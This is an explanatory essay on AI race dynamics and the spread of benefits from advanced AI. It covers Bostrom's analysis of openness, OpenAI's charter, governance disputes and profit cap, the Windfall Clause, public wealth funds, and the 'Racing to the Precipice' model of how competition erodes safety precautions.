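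Karpathy's objection limits Bostrom's argument. Followers can catch up more easily if the leader publishes, but if only the followers publish, the leader can combine their discoveries with its own secret ones and may extend its lead. OpenAI was a follower in 2017, so its openness could shorten Google's lead only if Google also kept publishing or if other rival laboratories gained more from OpenAI's work than Google did.

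### When one last idea decides the race

Bostrom described a situation in which openness would make it more likely that a small group captures the benefits of advanced AI. Suppose many people already own enough computing power for a superintelligent system (a surplus known as a hardware overhang), and only one idea is missing. If the rest of the knowledge is public, a few people who find that idea could set off a very fast takeoff on their own.

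He supported this with a small model in footnote 14 of his paper, which he called too simple to be realistic. Building the AI takes k key ideas. Each researcher finds any particular idea at a rate of r per year, so a person who works alone for y years has this chance of finding it:

p = 1 − e^(−ry)

A group of n people who share their work finds ideas n times as fast, so its chance of finding each one is:

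q = 1 − e^(−rny)

If a lone researcher has probability p of finding each idea and a group has probability q, their chances of finding all k ideas are p^k and q^k. The group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to find them all. For example, if p is 10%, q is 65% for a group of ten.

| Key ideas needed | Lone researcher succeeds | Group of ten succeeds | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 65% | 6.5-fold |
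| 2 | 1% | 42% | 42-fold |
| 3 | 0.1% | 28% | 276-fold |

When only one idea is needed, the group has ten times as many people but is only 6.5 times as likely to find it, because some members would find the same idea. When three ideas are needed, the group's advantage is far more than tenfold, because different members can each find one, while a person working alone must find all three.

Openness reduces this advantage by giving everyone the earlier ideas. In a closed field, a project that needs three ideas must find them all itself. If other researchers have published two, it has only one left to find, and the large group's advantage falls from 276-fold to 6.5-fold.

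The table compares chances of success within a fixed period, but in a race it also matters who finishes first. On the same assumptions, if both sides continue until one succeeds, the lone researcher beats the group of ten in about 0.9% of races that need three ideas and 9.1% of races that need one. There may also be many lone researchers. If a hundred of them compete with one group of ten to find a single missing idea, one of the hundred finds it first in 91% of cases.

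The model leaves out computing power because it represents a case where everybody has enough. By 2017 Sutskever believed that the important experiments required thousands of processors, and an amateur could not have run them. If he was right, the case in which a final insight decides everything was becoming less realistic, and openness was shifting influence towards large companies rather than small groups. This could change again if somebody found a way to build powerful systems on cheap hardware.

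Bostrom also thought that publishing science and code would make AI harder for a government to nationalise, since more laboratories in more countries could build it. Publishing what a system can do would make this easier, because officials would know when and where to intervene. So a developer that revealed its capabilities but not its methods might keep its lead over rivals but lose the project to the state.

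### Whether many AI systems keep one another in check

Altman had told Levy that many AI systems would restrain a bad one. Bostrom considered a version of this argument in which people lose control of a system instead of misusing it. Other systems of similar strength, still under human control, might then limit the damage.

He found the argument unconvincing. Several powerful systems can check one another without protecting anybody else. Humans have competed with one another throughout history, and this did little to protect the other hominid species that once shared the planet. Systems also interact in ways their owners do not expect. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, simple trading programs contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices.

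Openness could weaken the check. If laboratories build on the same published code, their systems may share a fault and fail together. Bostrom noted that a single developer could deliberately create several evenly matched systems, though these might also be similar to one another. He could not tell whether openness would lead to more diverse AIs.

He could imagine the check working, with AIs competing for human customers as companies do. But companies compete under a state that enforces the law. Without such a state, he suggested, a better comparison might be seventeenth-century Europe, with AIs as the strong states and human populations as small principalities in need of a protector. A close race may therefore prevent one developer from taking everything but still leave most people dependent on the strongest systems.

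### Openness that can be withdrawn

In slides from January 2017, Bostrom recommended "openness for now". He also proposed that trusted leading groups later coordinate or pool their research, gain the ability to withhold algorithms until sharing them was safe, and credibly commit to sharing benefits and influence. Early openness would bring its usual advantages at little risk, and secrecy near the end of development would preserve some of the leader's freedom to slow down.

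But monopoly also becomes a serious danger near the end of development. If a laboratory can stop publishing whenever it likes, its present openness does not guarantee that others will have access to the advanced AI it eventually builds. Bostrom concluded that reversible openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI". The approach Sutskever described to his colleagues in 2016 has this weakness, because OpenAI would become less open just when competitors and the public had most reason to want access.

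An irreversible commitment to openness would do more to reduce racing. Bostrom thought that competitors who expected a full share of the benefits even if they lost would have less reason to hurry and would find it easier to cooperate. A strong culture of publication, or promises that developers could not easily break, might create that expectation. But such a commitment would also bind a laboratory that had discovered something too dangerous to publish. Bostrom added that changing from closed to open might be easier than changing back, which is a reason to begin closed and keep the option of opening later.

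A laboratory could therefore publish every algorithm without the gains being widely shared, because the owners of large computers might keep the profits. It could also keep its algorithms secret but be legally bound to distribute what it earned. OpenAI moved towards this second arrangement in 2019, when it set up a company that limited investors' returns and assigned any excess to the non-profit.

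### The dispute over who would control OpenAI

The danger of monopoly soon arose inside OpenAI. In 2017 its leaders concluded that they needed far more money for computers than donors were likely to give, and they and Musk discussed creating a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) stated that Musk had demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive.

Musk described his proposal differently at the time. He wrote in September 2017 that he would "unequivocally have initial control" of the company, but that this would change quickly. He expected to have 25% of the influence on a board that would grow to about sixteen people. He thought he should probably lose if all the other members opposed him.

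Sutskever and Brockman were not reassured. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, they wrote to Musk that the proposed structure offered "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, was their term for AI at or above human level. They reminded Musk that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which they all feared Hassabis might create, and argued that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator. In the same email, they told Altman that they did not understand why being chief executive mattered so much to him.

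Musk ended the discussions that day. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he supported a proposal from Karpathy to attach it to Tesla, whose revenue could pay for the research. The others wanted to keep OpenAI separate. Musk left the board in February. The dispute shows a gap in the original plan, which focused on keeping power from concentrating in other companies and gave much less guidance on how to divide power within OpenAI if it won.

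The same events later became central to Musk's lawsuit. In 2022 he had complained to Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was "a bait and switch", given how much of its early money he had provided. OpenAI answered his claims by publishing emails in which he had himself asked for control of a for-profit company. The lawsuit concerns what OpenAI's leaders owed to a founder and to their original mission. It is relevant to the question of monopoly mainly because the correspondence shows that each side feared what the other would do with sole control.

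### The Charter and the retreat from publishing

In April 2018 OpenAI adopted a charter on how it would behave as AGI came closer. It promised to use its influence for the benefit of all and to avoid uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". This promise covers the sharing of benefits directly, without relying on competition to spread them, but OpenAI would itself judge which concentrations of power were undue.

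OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to individual agreements, but a typical condition would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. When OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, it repeated that it would be willing to merge with such a project even if its investors received little or nothing.

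This promise was meant to prevent a dangerous race in the final stage of development, but it conflicts with the founders' original idea. If the two leading laboratories joined forces, their combined project might be far ahead of everyone else. It could then take the time to be careful, but outsiders would have to rely on it to share the benefits, since no close rival would limit its power. The outcome would depend on how the merged project was governed and on whether OpenAI had been right to call its partner value-aligned.

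The Charter also changed what OpenAI promised to publish. *OpenAI Email Archives* reproduces a draft that Altman sent to Musk. In it, OpenAI said that it published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, and that it would instead share more work on safety, policy and standards. Musk replied that the draft sounded fine.

The reduction came within a year, in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and at first released only a smaller version, citing the danger of misuse. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI omitted the model's size, its training data and the amount of computing power used, and gave both competition and safety as reasons. Safety had been part of the plan since Sutskever's 2016 email. Competition is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to make its work available to everyone, because withholding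 methods from competitors helps a leading laboratory stay ahead.

The promise to assist a rival also became less certain. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over OpenAI's conversion to a more conventional company, compared several arrangements. Under one, the promise would have lapsed by default, while another preserved it with the rest of the Charter. According to index.vn, the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 did not mention stepping aside for another project. The Charter remained on OpenAI's website afterwards, so the omission suggests a change of emphasis more than a formal withdrawal.

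### Whether OpenAI made the race closer

OpenAI's entry probably made the race closer, though not immediately and not mainly through openness. It initially hired researchers such as Sutskever away from Google and made others more expensive to hire, which slightly weakened the leader and strengthened a follower. But OpenAI remained far behind in computing power, and some of its published work helped DeepMind. In December 2018, Musk put the probability of OpenAI being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%" without a dramatic change in execution and resources.

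OpenAI then made large changes to its funding and published less. By December 2024 it was describing itself as the leading AI research laboratory. Even if that greatly overstated its position, Google had a serious rival. Musk, a founder who had left OpenAI, had by then started another, xAI, which OpenAI dates to March 2023 and describes as a direct competitor. An organisation founded to prevent one company's monopoly had thus helped to produce at least two new contenders.

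Without OpenAI, Google might have kept a lead of several years, or another well-funded laboratory might have appeared, since the relevant ideas were largely public and investors were becoming interested. OpenAI challenged Google by raising money, buying computing power and keeping more of its work to itself, rather than by the method Musk and Altman had described to Levy. The public got another competitor, but not the free access to OpenAI's technology that Altman had promised.

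## Why a wide spread of benefits is valued, and other ways to secure it

OpenAI's founders assumed that the benefits of AI should reach everyone. Bostrom gave a narrower argument for spreading them in footnote 23 of his paper on openness. He thought a close race was easiest to defend on a person-affecting view, which gives special weight to people who already exist, because a close race raises the chance that each of them gets some of the benefits. On a time-neutral impersonal view, which counts all present and future welfare equally, he thought reducing existential risk mattered most, and a close race did badly by that standard.

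### A small share compared with no share

The footnote's argument rests on self-interest. Most people gain less from an extra dollar the richer they are, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. Bostrom concluded that receiving some non-trivial fraction of a future civilisation's resources, rather than none, matters far more to a person than whether that fraction is large or small. Those resources could be astronomically large, so the argument works even if returns diminish only at very high levels of wealth.

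Logarithmic utility, a common assumption in economics, shows the size of the effect. If w is a person's wealth as a multiple of what they have now, their utility is:

u = ln(w)

Present wealth then has a utility of 0, and each tenfold increase adds 2.3. Suppose eight billion people start with equal wealth, and an equal share of the future would make each of them a billion times richer.

| Prospect | Expected wealth, as a multiple of present wealth | Expected utility |
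|---|---|---|
| An equal share for certain | 1 billion | 20.7 |
| A share 99% smaller, for certain | 10 million | 16.1 |
| A one-in-eight-billion chance of owning everything | 1 billion | 0.000000005 |

Losing 99% of the equal share reduces its utility by less than a quarter. The lottery ticket has the same expected wealth as the equal share but is almost worthless, because owning everything has a utility of only 43.5 and the holder has a one in eight billion chance of getting it. Someone with $100,000 should sell the ticket for a tenth of a cent. This assumes that the losers keep what they have now. If the winner took that too, the ticket would be even worse.

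Returns to wealth might diminish more slowly in future than they do today. *Superintelligence* itself raises this possibility, according to *Superintelligence 28*, the reading group's thread on collaboration. A rich person today soon runs out of time to enjoy more entertainment, but future wealth might buy more time. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) also acknowledges that some people want to have more than others do, and that no amount of growth can satisfy all of them.

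The argument from diminishing returns has a more serious limit. It supports a guaranteed minimum for everybody, which a monopolist could also provide. In the 2025 paper, Bostrom imagines one slightly generous person who owns 1,000 galaxies and divides 0.1% of them among all existing people. Each would receive about ten solar systems, enough to meet almost any personal need many times over.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. If a state were so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent life, it would matter enormously that it gave 0.1% instead of nothing, but whether it gave 1% or 10% might matter much less. They write that such a future could be secured if many actors with different values each had some influence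 over it, or if one extremely powerful actor were slightly generous.

A close race makes it more likely that several groups will share the benefits of advanced AI. For a self-interested person, the advantage of this over a monopoly depends on the chance that a monopolist would give them nothing. The advantage is small if that chance is one in a thousand, but very large if the likely monopolist is a dictator who regards most of humanity as a nuisance.

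### Fairness, need and insurance

Fairness supports a wide distribution even where self-interest does not. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would share the risk of a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, so Bostrom and colleagues argue that she should also share the benefits if the project succeeds. Ordinary compensation would not work after the worst outcome, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. They propose a general principle that people should be compensated for the risk itself when others expose them to it. They add that this principle should not discourage useful experiments, which also bring benefits that the experimenter cannot collect.

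People may also have a claim as contributors. *Democratising AI* (2023) points out that generative AI draws its economic value from training data that took centuries of human effort to produce. This is a reason to pay writers, programmers and artists, but a weaker reason to pay people whose work never entered a training set.

Another reason to value a wide spread is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the priority view, which holds that a gain matters more morally the worse off its recipient is. On this view, a thousand dollars should go to a family without clean water before a comfortable family, even if both would benefit equally. This supports directing the gains of AI to the poor. A close race between companies in rich countries does not do that by itself, and neither does a change in who is rich. Bostrom and colleagues observe that people who favour redistribution usually want less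 inequality, and would not be satisfied if a few of the poor swapped places with the rich.

Nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, so almost everyone has a reason to insure against ending up with nothing by agreeing now to share the proceeds. The same reasoning applies to power, since most people would rather be certain of controlling their own lives than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Bostrom and colleagues infer that individuals should keep some guaranteed power or inalienable rights, as well as an income.

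It is also uncertain what a small group in control would want. Bostrom wrote that the value of preventing capture by such a group depends partly on what one expects it to want. If nobody can tell whether its members would be philanthropists or tyrants, dividing influence keeps the outcome from depending on one set of wishes. Dividing influence also protects values that many people hold weakly. For example, a government that cares a little about animals may permit factory farming while other ways of producing meat are expensive, but a very rich government with the same priorities could abolish it at trivial cost. A ruler who did not care about animals would never abolish it, however rich the world became.

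### When capture by a few could be better

These arguments are much weaker if value rises in proportion to resources. Suppose every additional happy life adds the same amount of value, whenever the person lives. Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate that the stars within reach could support roughly 10³⁵ human lives. The eight billion people alive now are less than one part in 10²⁵ of that. Giving each of them a comfortable share would hardly affect total value, which would depend on how the owners used the remaining resources.

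Suppose a tenth of the people likely to hold power would use distant resources to create flourishing lives, and the rest would use them to build monuments to themselves. If value is proportional to the resources used for flourishing lives, it would be ten times better for the well-intentioned tenth to capture everything than for the whole group to divide the resources equally. But a person who only wanted a decent share for everyone alive would see little difference between the two.

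But a group chosen at random would have only a 10% chance of good aims, so capture would on average realise a tenth of the possible value, the same as division. Capture does better on average only if the likely winner has better aims than powerful people in general. If ruthless people were more likely to win, so that well-intentioned groups won only 5% of races, capture would realise half as much value on average as division.

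Anyone defending capture by a small group therefore needs both the premise that value grows in proportion to resources and evidence about the particular group. The group's own confidence is poor evidence. Bostrom remarked, in discussing openness, that most groups will probably regard themselves as exceptionally altruistic whether or not they are. Someone who favours a wide distribution needs to show either that returns diminish or that people now alive have special claims, and also that a monopolist might give those people nothing.

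On the time-neutral view, humanity's odds of survival also matter a great deal, and a close race may lower them. Someone who holds this view could therefore oppose a close race even if they didn't trust anyone seeking a monopoly.

### How competition could leave many people with nothing

Several rivals might not pass the gains on to anyone else, and Bostrom's worry about digital workers suggests why. Suppose a digital accountant costs $1 an hour to run and earns $5. Its owner makes $4 an hour from each copy and so has a reason to add more copies. As copies multiply, the price of accountancy falls, and owners stop adding them only when the last one earns no more than $1 an hour.

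A human accountant would then compete for work that pays $1 an hour. One country could protect digital workers or limit their number by law, but Bostrom expected production to move to places with looser rules. Software can move more easily than people, and its customers may hardly notice where it runs.

The owners might gain while everyone who depends on wages loses. Bostrom and colleagues note that income from capital has always been less evenly spread than wages, so AI that replaces most human labour could make incomes much more unequal. Even with ten evenly matched AI companies, a person with no savings could end up without an income. By the reasoning of footnote 23, this is the most important outcome to avoid.

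The welfare of digital workers may matter too. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest requiring anyone who creates a digital mind to set aside enough money to support it. States support children whose parents fail to provide for them, but without such a rule a state could not promise the same to every new digital mind, because owners could create unlimited numbers of them.

If digital minds could vote and owners could copy them freely, people could buy elections by paying for copies that shared their opinions. A democracy would have to deny votes to some minds much like our own, restrict the creation of such minds, or let people buy voting power.

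Low prices could offset some of these losses, and governments could tax the owners and pay everyone else. Bostrom thought the long-run result was hard to predict because it might depend mainly on choices made after advanced AI arrives. He worried that rivals who cannot coordinate may be unable to make those choices.

### The Windfall Clause

It may be possible to spread the gains directly, whoever wins the race and however long their lead. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed that AI companies make a binding promise to give away part of any extremely large future profits. The companies would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of earning that much. A full report of the same title followed in 2020.

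The amount a company owes depends on its profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each higher rate applies only to the profit within its band. In one example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profit in this band | Payment |
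|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1–1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1–10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would owe $488 billion a year, a little under 10% of its profit. That is about $61 for each of eight billion people, which would greatly help some of the poorest but would not replace a lost wage. The payments become much larger as a company approaches a monopoly of the world economy. If its profits were half of gross world product, it would owe about 22% of gross world product at the same rates, or $7,300 per person in the 2060 example.

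The first rate is low so that a company approaching windfall profits would start with small payments, which would show that it intends to honour the promise and give everyone a chance to test the system. The top rate is well below 100% so that the company always gains from earning more.

A company could make this promise cheaply because it probably won't have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company has a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit and would then owe $488 billion every year for ever. Discounting future payments at about 10% a year, they put the promise's value in 2019 at $649 million in 2010 dollars. A rate of exactly 10% would give a value closer to $1 billion, but either sum is comparable to large corporate gifts. Gilead Sciences, the biggest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave $414 million, also in 2010 dollars.

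Diminishing returns make the promise an even smaller sacrifice for an individual owner. With logarithmic utility, giving up 10% of any fortune lowers the owner's utility by about 0.1 units, while becoming a billion times richer raises it by 20.7. The same money would mean far more to the recipients. Until the race ends, each owner also has a selfish reason to join an agreement that covers everyone, because they might lose.

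The low expected cost also helps American directors meet their legal duty to act in their company's interests. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts assess a decision by its expected cost when the directors made it. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg share options in 2005, when investors valued the company at only $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax, but this did not make the award improper.

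The obvious alternative to the windfall clause is taxation. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, because elected governments would decide how to spend the money. But they see two advantages in the clause. Its supporters need to persuade only a few companies rather than a political majority, and it could pay people in every country, whereas tax revenue mostly stays in the country that collects it.

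### Why a cheap promise may not bind the winner

The promise becomes expensive once a company has won. The company in the example then owes $488 billion every year with certainty and no longer needs insurance against losing. Its shareholders may also see no diminishing returns, because a pension fund with millions of members can use an extra billion dollars about as well as the previous billion.

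AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued in a 2020 critique, published by Cullen (2022) in *Jan Leike*, that a company with $11 trillion in annual profits could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause. This assumes that the clause would take nearly all of the profits. The company would owe about $1.7 trillion a year at the rates in the table, given the same gross world product. But even a small fraction of that would pay for an unprecedented legal campaign, and the charities on the other side might have very little money until they won.

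The company might also avoid the clause without openly breaking it. For example, before the profits arrive, it could sell its most promising division to a company that hasn't signed such a clause. The charities would then have to persuade a court that the division was worth an enormous sum when it was sold, even though it had earned very little by then.

*The windfall clause has a remedies problem*, an online post by a law student, examines what a court would do after a clear breach. The court might award damages or order specific performance, which means the company must do what it promised. The post recommends a clause under which the company issues a special class of shares, because a court is more likely to order a company to hand over something that the other side cannot buy elsewhere.

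Shares would also reduce the temptation to break the promise, because recipients could own them before anyone had won. To break it after becoming rich, the company would have to take property from people who already held it, which is usually harder to do and to justify than refusing to give money away.

These improvements help only while the winner obeys the courts. A company that collects most of an industry's profits must still obey them, but a group with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore them. The clause is therefore weakest against the highest degree of monopoly, which was Bostrom's main concern. A close race could complement the clause here, since a company can be made to pay if its rivals and government remain powerful.

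Companies must also want to sign. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) analyses the proposal using a model of competition between AI developers, in which firms need a reason to join and must believe one another's commitments. A company that expects its rivals to break their promises gains little insurance from making its own.

### OpenAI's profit cap and its replacement

OpenAI made a promise of this kind in 2019, when it limited investors' returns. Its first outside investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and the non-profit would get the rest. An investment of $10 million could return no more than $1 billion, even if the company came to dominate the world economy.

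OpenAI abandoned the cap before it had limited anyone's returns. In May 2025 Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did in a world with many strong AI companies. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a recapitalisation that gave investors and employees ordinary shares with no limit on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the company's directors and received about 26% of the company, then worth roughly $130 billion. It also received a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

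A simplified calculation shows what changed. Suppose investors had put in $20 billion, with all returns capped at 100 times the investment, so that they could receive at most $2 trillion. This leaves out the warrant and assumes that later share issues do not reduce the foundation's 26%.

| Total value to distribute | Non-profit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
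| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $98 trillion | $26 trillion |

OpenAI's actual caps varied between investors, so the point at which one arrangement becomes better than the other is uncertain. Whatever the exact figures, the foundation does better under the new structure if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse if OpenAI captures a large part of the world's wealth, which is the outcome the cap was meant for.

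Altman's reason was that close competition had made these extreme outcomes less likely. If so, keeping the cap should have cost investors little. Their preference for ordinary shares suggests that they still took such outcomes into account, or disliked an unusual structure that made OpenAI's shares harder to value and sell. Investors who could invest in a rival without a cap were also in a strong position to ask OpenAI to remove its own. Competition can therefore weaken a voluntary promise to share benefits while also making monopoly less likely.

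The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states, examined OpenAI's plan and obtained commitments before letting it proceed. They could bargain because OpenAI was still subject to the law, but their involvement did not preserve the cap.

### Open global investment

Bostrom's 2025 proposal would spread the gains through ownership. Companies that develop AGI would sell shares to people and governments around the world. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate their work and promise not to seize the companies. Bostrom considers this close to the present situation, since anyone with a brokerage account can already buy shares in Alphabet or Meta. In a preamble to a later version, he said that he did not have very high conviction in the model and wanted to develop it so that people could compare it with other options.

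The proposal allows for either one AGI company or several. If there were one, governments would help it gain a big lead by subsidising it and restricting its rivals' access to chips. Bostrom's 2017 argument had linked a long lead to a greater chance that a small group monopolises the benefits. Under this proposal, the company could have a long lead, and so enough time to be careful, while shareholders in many countries received its profits.

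Bostrom compares his model with an AI project owned by the American government. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and the other 95.8% of the world's people had none, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92. Taxes on the profits would spread the gains further, and competition between several companies would pass some of the gains to customers.

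By the reasoning of footnote 23, the number of people who get nothing matters more here than the Gini coefficient, and a large part of the world's population owns no shares. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people too poor to invest, but his model does not require them to.

Influence could also be much less equal than profits. In Bostrom's example, shares in one class carry one vote each, while shares in another, partly for founders, carry 1,000. If the second class made up 1% of the shares and all the rest had one vote, its holders would control 91% of the votes. Bostrom would like voting power to be widely distributed, but a founder who wants to keep control has a reason to resist.

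The model secures commitment better than a pledge to donate does, because investors would hold their shares from the start and property law already protects them. Wealthy and politically powerful people in many countries would also lose money if anyone broke the rules. The main remaining danger is that the host government takes over the company, especially if AGI becomes vital to national security. Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad. He also describes a technical safeguard that would let data centres run only while enough countries kept sending them cryptographic messages. Two-thirds of the countries, for example, could then shut the company down by withholding their messages.

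Bostrom concedes that if superintelligence produces astronomical wealth, his model might add little, since even a tiny indirect stake or a small gift would satisfy most needs. But he doubts that this prospect would reassure a rival government today, because states, charities and generous individuals may behave differently after such a transformation. Shares that visibly rise in value might do more to convince a rival that it doesn't need to race or sabotage the leader.

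### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund, which is an investment fund owned by a state, could hold shares on behalf of people who own none. The state may spend the income on public services or pay it to citizens. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic included national funds with stakes in AI among the policies to consider if AI changed the economy very quickly. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American citizen a stake in the growth AI produces.

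If such a fund owned 10% of the company in the Windfall Clause example and the company paid out its whole $5 trillion profit, the fund would receive $500 billion a year, almost the same as the clause would raise. This would be about $1,470 for each of 340 million Americans, with nothing for anyone else, or about $62 each if it were divided among eight billion people.

The state would have to acquire its shares early, before it could know which company would succeed. It could buy a stake in every serious contender, as Bostrom suggests for private investors who fear that one company will become a monopolist. The fund would then receive something whoever won. But the fund would be only as secure as the government that owned it. A later government could spend the capital or pay only its supporters, and a company that gained power over the government could end the payments.

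People in countries without an AI industry would still depend on foreign generosity, unless their own governments bought shares. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that 5% of world output could give everyone $40,000 a year, but only once the world economy was 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. In 2017, 5% would have been about $530 each.

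## What a close race costs in safety

A windfall clause or a public wealth fund helps people only if they survive the arrival of advanced AI, and a close race may make survival less likely. Bostrom's reasons were that a developer with a short lead may be unable to stop for safety work or to use a safety method that weakens its system.

### Pausing and accepting a handicap

The size of a developer's lead matters for safety if some safety work can't be done in advance. Some control methods may depend on the details of a particular system, so that developers can invent or install them only once the rest of it is nearly complete. Bostrom imagined a method that takes six months to design, build and test after the AI otherwise works. A developer two years ahead of a rival that skips this work could do it and still finish eighteen months before the rival, but with a lead of only two months it would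 finish four months after it.

A leader that pauses for six months to do safety work loses no ground if its follower pauses for the same six months, so the danger comes from rivals willing to skip that work. If each close rival independently has a 10% chance of being willing to skip it, the chance that at least one will do so is 19% with two rivals and 65% with ten.

A safety method may also slow the system down or limit what it can do. In Bostrom's example, a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, so work that takes the unsafe system a day takes the safe one more than three months. A company level with its rivals could not accept that slowdown, though a coalition with far more computing power than anyone else perhaps could.

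The handicap might last only until researchers found a method that reduced performance less. If it were permanent, Bostrom thought the frontrunner could use its lead to bring about enough global coordination to prevent anyone from launching faster but less desirable systems. A developer that could do this would also nearly have the power to monopolise the benefits. A close race is supposed to prevent any developer from gaining the long lead that would give it time to be cautious.

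### A model of the trade-off

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the problem into a small mathematical model, which appeared in a journal in 2016. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is:

score = c − s

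The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Enmity can be high even without hatred, because a team that expects the winner to share nothing also has a great deal to lose if a rival wins.

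The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with caution. When μ is large, a team gains little by skipping precautions, because the differences in ability between teams are usually greater than any advantage it could get that way. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

### How the leader's margin limits its safety

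Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a margin Δ. The second team can win only by being less careful than the leader by more than that margin:

s₂ < s₁ − Δ

If it does this, its chance of a safe success is just under s₁ − Δ, and that is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s₁(1 − e). The leader is secure as long as undercutting it brings no gain:

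s₁ − Δ ≤ s₁(1 − e), or s₁ ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants its AI to work, so it chooses the highest level of safety that still keeps the second team out. That level is Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e.

For example, let the margin be 0.2 and the enmity 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To win, the second team would have to go below 0.2, for an expected payoff slightly less than the 0.2 it gets by letting the leader win. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, it would lose the race, because the second team could then expect almost 0.4 from winning and only 0.3 from holding back.

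| Leader's margin, Δ | Safety if e = 1 | Safety if e = 0.5 | Safety if e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The margin is the leader's advantage in capability, measured against the amount of capability a team must give up to be completely safe. With a margin of 0.25, the leader is ahead by a quarter of that amount. The same lead in months could therefore be ample if safety means giving up little capability and useless if it means giving up a lot.

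Halving the enmity raises safety as much as doubling the margin, so reducing enmity can make a close race safer without giving anyone a longer lead. Bostrom later suggested that AI developers could own shares in one another or form joint ventures, so that each would still gain if a rival won. A binding promise to share the winnings could have a similar effect, provided that it included the losers and they believed it.

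### What the teams know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know nobody's, including their own. The second case is less strange than it sounds, because a laboratory may know its staff and budget without knowing how hard advanced AI is to build. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
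|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In the model, the race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weaker. When capabilities are public, even an excellent leader takes risks if an excellent rival is close behind. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

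Adding teams makes the race closer. The average margin between first and second is μ/(n + 1) for n teams, or 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. If capabilities are public and the margin stays the same, extra teams further back do not affect the leader's safety.

Bostrom drew on this model when he noted that publishing what AI systems can do might make a race more dangerous, even if it gave rivals no help in building them. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) viewed public information more favourably in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states racing for a military technology. In their model, states compete less when they learn they are far apart but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. On balance, public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance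 greatly raises the chance of winning. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes the most decisive race possible, in which the highest score always wins.

### The assumptions that drive the result

Several features of the model push teams towards recklessness. Only the first AI counts, so a team that finishes second cannot compete later. Precautions always reduce a team's score. No government sets a minimum level of safety. If one did, and the rule bound every team equally, they would compete on capability alone.

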